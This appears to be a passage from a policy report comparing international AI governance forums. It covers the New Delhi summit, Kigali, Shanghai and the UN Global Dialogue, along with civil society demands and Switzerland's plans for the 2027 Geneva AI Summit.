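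The strategy depends on national governments to carry it out. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They also found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa in August 2025, although Adan and colleagues say Kenya has one with a permanent team. The two papers may define an institute differently.

### Do present harms and frontier risks compete?

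*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that AI safety has come to dominate AI politics and institutions, and that the safety literature contains no attempts to address racial harm. The second claim depends partly on which papers count as safety research, since researchers who study bias often publish under other labels.

African policy documents show nearly the opposite pattern. Iluobe and Selvan found much discussion of disinformation and bias in them, but very little of frontier systems. Because the documents hardly mention catastrophe, concern about it cannot have displaced attention to present harms there.

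The summit texts partly support the idea that frontier risks and present harms compete for attention. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. In Paris, rights and inequality got more attention as safety got less, which fits this idea. But in New Delhi, governments left out both frontier risks and human rights, and wrote mostly about adoption. Campaigners against present harms therefore cannot count on gaining the attention that frontier risks lose.

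Frontier risks and problems such as bias and privacy are more likely to compete for priority within a single organisation. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope to frontier risks, and a testing institute with ten staff has to decide what to test first. But many of the remedies would help with both kinds of problem.

| Remedy | Effect on present harms | Effect on frontier risks |
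|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages and settings | Find discrimination and dangerous advice | Find safeguards that fail outside English |
| Access for independent testers | Makes audits for bias possible | Makes tests for dangerous abilities possible |
| Monitoring after release | Finds wrongful decisions | Finds misuse and unexpected behaviour |
| Appeals to a human official | Restore lost benefits | Little |
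| Limits on access to the most capable models | Little, and may deepen dependence | Make misuse harder |

One proposal would combine several of these. In an essay, Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland start a discussion about an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently and in context. The institution could help developing countries that cannot afford their own tests. Whether it served people facing harm now would depend on who chose what to audit.

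Some remedies conflict. Keeping the most capable models in a few closely watched companies could make a biological attack less likely, but it would leave every other country more dependent on those companies. Open models that governments can run themselves would reduce that dependence, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. A union fighting an unfair algorithm needs the test results to be public, but publishing a test of whether a model helps with weapons could assist an attacker.

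Safety work can harm data workers, who label violent and abusive material so that models can learn to avoid it. Reducing this harm mostly takes money, since better pay and counselling would not make the models less safe.

### Which concerns reached the New Delhi results

The wish not to miss AI's benefits shaped the New Delhi results far more than any other concern. Most of the declaration reflects this wish, and the Global AI Impact Commons and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI are both meant to address it. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, far fewer than endorsed the declaration, which took note of the charter.

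The companies then voluntarily committed to language testing. This addresses only half of the researchers' complaint, since it does not give institutes in countries like Kenya the means to run the tests themselves.

Governments did less to address worries about dependence. They endorsed wider access to AI resources and respect for national sovereignty, but a country can have access to a foreign system and still depend on it completely. Mishra considers the summit a lost opportunity for a Global South alliance on dependence, because India sought investment from large technology companies and joined the American-led Pax Silica. India did sign a joint agreement with Brazil at the summit, despite their different approaches to regulation.

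Of the present harms, the declaration includes AI's energy demands and workers' need for new skills, but not wrongful loss of welfare, surveillance or the treatment of data workers.

The summit's declaration reduced catastrophic risk to unspecified "security aspects". Its working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The declaration instead includes a "Trusted AI Commons", which seems to be the same idea without the word "safety". This commons could still become useful to testers in Nairobi or Dhaka, but it gives their governments no say in how a frontier developer tests or releases a model.

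## How other forums compare: Kigali, Shanghai and the United Nations

Critics blame New Delhi's weak results partly on who attended and who led. Three meetings outside the summit series help test this. An African government hosted the Kigali meeting in April 2025, and African governments endorsed the result. China, which builds frontier models and offers its technology to other countries, hosted the Shanghai meeting in July 2026. Every country could take part in the United Nations (UN) meeting in Geneva that same month. If a Global South host or a wider membership led to firmer results, at least one of these meetings should have produced an outcome that ranks higher on the yardstick than the New Delhi Declaration.

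| Forum | Who took part | Who set the agenda | Main product | Follow-up | Place on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali, April 2025 | Over 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries | Rwanda and its partners | Africa Declaration, endorsed by 49 of the African Union's 55 members | A planned fund and an Africa AI Council | First step, with plans for the third |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | Officials, scholars and companies | China | Offers of training and infrastructure | China's World AI Cooperation Organisation | Uncertain |
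| UN Dialogue, July 2026 | Several thousand people from over 170 countries | Two co-chairs, under a UN resolution | A summary by the co-chairs | Further Dialogues and a yearly scientific report | Below the first step for the Dialogue, third for the scientific panel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 countries | India | Declaration, endorsed by 90 countries and two international bodies | None in the declaration | First step |

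### Kigali: an African host and an African text

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa with the World Economic Forum as a partner, which gave businesses access there too. The clearest difference from New Delhi was in African support. Forty-nine African governments endorsed the Kigali declaration, and only twelve endorsed India's ten months later. A lack of interest in AI is unlikely to explain why at least 37 governments backed the first text but not the second. The most likely reasons are that Kigali was closer and that the governments were endorsing a plan for their own continent.

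The African governments that met in Kigali were also more specific about development than the New Delhi signatories. They sought $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund, while the signatories in New Delhi named no sum. The governments in Kigali also backed an Africa AI Council, which could coordinate policy between summits.

Having an African host changed what the Kigali text was about and who supported it, but did not make it more binding. The fund and the council would reach the third step only once somebody paid for them. African governments could bind themselves on some matters, such as how their police use facial recognition, but however many of them agree, they have much less power over a frontier AI developer in California or Hangzhou.

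### Shanghai: an offer from a supplier

The annual World AI Conference in Shanghai combines a trade fair with policy speeches. At the 2025 conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. By July 2026 Beijing was courting the Global South with training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global governance, as Chen reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026).

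A permanent organisation could keep the same staff working on the same promises after the host changes, which the summit series can't do. That would put it on the third step. To go further, its members would have to accept inspections or obligations. A government thinking of joining would want to know who pays for the organisation and whether the other members could outvote China. Until its membership and powers are clear, it is safer to treat the organisation as a Chinese offer than as a governance outcome.

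Speakers in Shanghai argued for adoption much as India had. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. Enkhbayar no longer holds office, so his remarks are weak evidence of what the Mongolian government wants, let alone the Global South. But many African strategies also put participation before regulation.

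Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing wanted international organisations to make national AI governance systems work together better. This aim is more modest than a common rule because each country would keep its own laws, though companies and regulators could move between them more easily. It would suit governments that already have AI laws more than those that have none.

In New Delhi five months earlier, Michael Kratsios had offered developing countries American chips and models. Having two rival suppliers may well help a ministry in Ulaanbaatar or Nairobi, which can use one offer to negotiate a better price and terms on the other. Neither offer gives the buyer a say in how a developer tests its next model. The Shanghai conference also shows why "a Global South host" should not be treated as a single condition. China falls within the definition used here, but its interests on frontier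 AI are closer to those of the United States than to Rwanda's.

### The United Nations: everybody invited, nothing to sign

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. People from more than 170 countries attended, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), making it broader than any summit in the series. Under the 2025 General Assembly resolution that created it, the Dialogue has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

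Under the same resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate a declaration. The Dialogue therefore falls slightly below the first step of the yardstick, because governments do not endorse the summary. This means the forum with the widest membership had the least binding outcome. That was partly by design, as it let governments that would have disputed every line of a declaration attend without risk.

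The UN's scientific panel is a firmer result. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue received the panel's annual report, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). This puts the panel on the third step, alongside the International AI Safety Report. The two differ mainly in that scientists from Africa and Latin America have the same status as Europeans on the UN panel, while most Global South experts on the safety report are advisers. However, governments approve the panel's members, and nobody has to act on either group's findings.

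### What India said at the UN

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior minister for external affairs, led India's delegation. He told the Dialogue that responsible AI governance must rest on "preserving human oversight, upholding human rights, and preventing its misuse", and said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. Some speakers at the summit raised human rights, but the declaration India steered does not contain the phrase.

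India's government used firmer language at the UN than in its own summit's declaration, less than five months apart. The simplest explanation is that a minister can give a speech without other countries' agreement, while the declaration had to be acceptable to the United States, China and 88 other countries. The contrast is decent evidence that seeking endorsements affects wording, though India might also have had its own reasons for keeping human rights out of the declaration.

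Singh, a recent summit host, also called the UN the appropriate place to build consensus on AI governance. He said that the Global South could not take part meaningfully while "glaring capacity gaps" between countries remained. His description fits Kenya's position in AI testing. He also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although it has no power to decide the kind of matters he was discussing.

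### What civil society asked for

Civil society had a better place on the UN programme than in New Delhi. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network with 73 member organisations, gave a keynote at a plenary in the governments' segment. The lists for the New Delhi leaders' plenary and business roundtable include no comparable speaker. The organisers of the UN event had also held at least three online consultations. Even so, APC published a joint letter to the co-chairs about participation, which suggests that groups were still worried about access.

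In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima mostly argued against starting from scratch. He told governments that he felt "a bit uneasy", and said countries had not finished getting digital governance right but were already under pressure to design a new architecture for AI. He wanted them to learn from older processes such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society have worked together for years. APC's other priorities that week included corporate accountability, gender equality and community-run internet connections, according to its *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026).

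This is a reasonable objection to the summits as well as to the Dialogue. A digital rights group with four staff can't follow five processes, and governments with small foreign ministries have the same difficulty. But the Internet Governance Forum can't bind anyone either, so continuity would help groups take part without making the results more binding.

Two civil society coalitions made much larger demands. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) describes the emerging AI order as illegitimate, and argues that "the many summits and conversations" about AI governance have failed to deal with its central injustices. The coalitions asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

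- End "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South without giving its people power over the results.
- Apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to cooperation on AI.
- Address the impunity of companies along the data and AI supply chain.
- Design rules for data that lead to global equity.
- Invest in public compute for the whole world.

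The second demand comes from climate diplomacy, where every country shares a duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and have more money must do more to fix it. For AI, this would probably mean that the United States, China and other rich countries paid for much of the testing, training and compute that poorer ones need. The principle has been hard to carry out in climate talks. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but met that target two years late, after long arguments over what counted.

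Public compute is the easiest of the five to check. An outsider could count the chips, see who was allowed to use them and ask who paid. If the countries using the machines had a share in running them, public compute would also address the complaint about dependence more directly than the "access to AI resources" that governments favoured in New Delhi.

The coalitions asked for duties and money, but the Dialogue can only discuss such demands and could not grant any of them. The US government, whose companies would bear much of the cost, also objects to the UN having a role. Civil society groups could speak at the UN and had a clearer programme than most governments, but they had no more control over the result than they had in New Delhi.

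### A small club or everybody

In their Oxford memo on the future of the summits, Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the work into a core track on advanced AI and a wider track on other questions. They list 16 possible members for the core track, none of them from Africa or Latin America.

They want a small core because small groups reach decisions more easily. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a text needs every government's consent, and each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a firm sentence. The chance that all of them accept it is 44% for 16 governments, 1% for 90, and about one in 20,000 for all 193 UN members.

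Real governments follow their allies and trade concessions, so these figures only illustrate the problem. The UN can also decide by majority vote, but a majority made up of countries with no frontier developers could outvote the United States without changing what any American company does.

A small club of governments also makes sense if the rules are for a few companies in a few countries. Around 170 governments could agree on how OpenAI should test its models and still have no authority over OpenAI. The United States and China together have authority over most of the companies concerned.

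That argument depends on the powerful members wanting a rule. The United States does not want one, and Kratsios would probably have said the same thing to a group of 16 as he did in New Delhi. A small membership makes agreement easier when the main problem is the number of parties, but it helps much less when the one indispensable party refuses.

The main objection is that the club's decisions would affect people outside it. This is unfair, and it also creates a practical problem because members may define the danger by their own circumstances. A club of large economies could easily adopt a dollar threshold like OpenAI's without noticing that losses large enough to ruin Rwanda's economy would fall below it. Countries with no say would also have less reason to cooperate later, for example by reporting incidents or testing models in their own languages.

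Banking provides a precedent for both sides. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants Geneva to become for the riskiest AI what Basel has been for the largest banks (*Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, 2026). The Basel Committee began in the 1970s as a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries. Its standards have no direct legal force, but national regulators wrote them into law, including in many countries that had no seat on the committee. A small group's rules therefore spread widely, and poorer countries ended up with rules that others had designed. The committee admitted Brazil, India, South Africa and several others only in 2009, after the financial crisis.

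A club can stay small without leaving out whole continents. In 2023, at the summit India hosted, the G20 made the African Union a member, which gave 55 countries a voice by adding one seat. In the simple model above, adding one seat for Africa and one for Latin America would lower the chance of agreement from 44% to 40%, which seems a small drop. The harder part is getting 55 governments to agree beforehand on what their representative will say. Latin America has no equally obvious body to send. A seat for the African Union would also do little for data labellers in Nairobi unless the union consulted them.

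Velasco and colleagues have a good reason to keep the core small in their two-track proposal, but that reason doesn't require excluding Africa and Latin America.

### Why seven meetings cannot settle the matter

The four summits and the three other forums differ in too many ways for Seoul to prove that small meetings work or for New Delhi to prove that large ones do not. Bletchley and Seoul were small, and both took place before the American administration changed in January 2025. Every larger meeting came afterwards, so nobody can tell from this record how much of the change in results came from the number of countries and how much from the change of administration.

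The effect of the host's location is also hard to isolate, because none of the seven was a small meeting with a Global South host that could be compared with Seoul. A host that wants a firm text may choose to invite few countries, so small membership may be a result of ambition rather than its cause. The forums also had different mandates. The General Assembly never asked the UN Dialogue to seek promises from companies, so the lack of them is weak evidence about what a universal body could do with a different mandate.

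A Global South host is not enough to produce firm rules, since the summits in Kigali and New Delhi produced none. Wide membership is not enough either. It is still unclear whether either factor makes firm rules less likely.

### What Switzerland plans for 2027

In August 2026, the Swiss government set out its approach to the Geneva summit, whose theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It has two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" is thus back among a host's official priorities, alongside prosperity. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate for the summit.

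UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss departments for communications and foreign affairs, gives more detail on the format. Officials wrote the papers in 2025, so the plans may have changed. They envisaged a two-day, invitation-only core summit, with catering for about 2,200 people, and a week of surrounding events for more than 10,000. About five working groups would prepare agreements beforehand. The officials proposed a meeting of ministers because inviting heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs.

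Like the Oxford proposal, the Swiss plan puts a smaller meeting inside a larger one, but the resemblance is mostly superficial. Velasco and colleagues would give the core a separate subject and a fixed membership, while the Swiss core is the main event of a general summit. With over 2,000 guests, the Swiss core would also be bigger than the Paris summit.

Geneva's preparations have at least been open to outsiders. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications is running a "Road to Geneva" event series, with consultations open to anyone from government, business, research or civil society. In May, its officials co-hosted an online workshop with MAP-AI, the project that had organised the largest civil society gathering in New Delhi. More than 65 people took part, and according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), the regional groups were notably consistent in asking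 for travel money, help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register of promises with a named owner and a deadline for each.

ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which came out of an earlier consultation, similarly called for inclusion as "a process", with more participation from the Global South and openness about how hosts choose topics and guests. According to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026), the consultation's organisers collected 55 written submissions through an open call, but their roundtable was by invitation only.

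| Lesson or request | Swiss plans so far |
|---|---|
| Include the Global South | A stated priority |
| Pay for travel | 30,000 francs for outside speakers and other important guests in the 2025 draft budget |
| Share control of the agenda | Open consultations, with the final decisions left to the government |
| Keep track of promises | An aim of more continuity, but no register in the August announcement |
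| Avoid duplicating the UN | A stated aim |
| Start work on a binding treaty | The government opposes a motion to do so |

The draft budget falls furthest short of the summit's aims on travel. It set aside 30,000 francs, enough to bring about a dozen people to Geneva at 2,500 francs a trip, while MAP-AI alone helped 52 experts attend the New Delhi summit. The same draft set aside 100,000 francs for a lounge for leaders and other VIPs. Outside funders might pay for more travel, and the travel budget may have room to grow because the summit's expected cost has since risen from about 5 million to 6 million francs.

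Sponsorship could work against broader participation. Under the 2025 plans, a sponsor paying at least 250,000 francs would get a seat on an official programme panel, six places at the core summit and two at a dinner for executives. A sponsorship of 5,000 francs would buy one place at a meeting that otherwise has no tickets for sale. Sponsors also needed a sufficient connection to Switzerland, which would exclude most groups from the Global South even if they could afford the fee.

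In August, the Swiss Federal Council promised that sponsors would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. A sponsor could sit on a panel without breaking that promise if officials chose the topic and the other speakers. But in New Delhi, business leaders got near the main stage much more easily than unions did, and a price list for sponsors would make that advantage official. The government could remove the doubt by publishing what each sponsor received.

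Switzerland also has national aims, much as France and India did. In September the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, said the most important goal was to show that "Switzerland offers the best basis" for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026, translated from German). Officials also had a diplomatic motive, according to the internal papers. They feared that the UN would move its digital policy work from Geneva to New York, and that Gulf states would attract international organisations to their own cities.

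### How firm Geneva's results might be

Swiss leaders have been less clear about what they want governments to agree on. At the UN Dialogue, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights on the internet. He wanted AI "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Two days later he welcomed international governance of AI provided it was "minimal", as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Either a short treaty on a few severe risks or another declaration with no enforceable commitments could satisfy both statements.

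Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who represents Switzerland in international talks on AI, describes the method more explicitly in *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss engineering academy SATW. He said the hosts would concentrate on topics with a chance of "the broadest possible consensus", because a small country can't impose its ideas. He also thinks an inclusive process gives results legitimacy. This is sensible diplomacy, but it could also lead to another New Delhi Declaration. If the hosts choose topics by how widely countries agree on them, the United States can narrow the agenda just by objecting.

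Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the Swiss parliament, and 14 colleagues want the government to use the summit to begin work on a binding international agreement on severe risks from the most capable AI. Such an agreement would be the fifth step of the yardstick. The government shares part of the concern but recommended in November that parliament reject the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

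The Swiss government has been more receptive to a motion from all the parliamentary groups that calls for a more ambitious summit and the funding for it. Andrey, who supports the motion, writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. He notes that developers still largely test their own models, and he suggests that Switzerland's national institute for cybersecurity testing become an independent AI laboratory. If the institute could examine frontier models and publish its findings, it would reach the fourth step, outside checking. It would need access from developers, which the British institute had trouble getting even after companies promised it at Bletchley.

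The public register that the MAP-AI workshop requested would be much easier to set up. It needs no treaty or American consent, and one or two staff could probably maintain it. Before the Geneva meeting, staff could enter the promises from Seoul and New Delhi, starting with the frameworks that Mistral and Zhipu never published.
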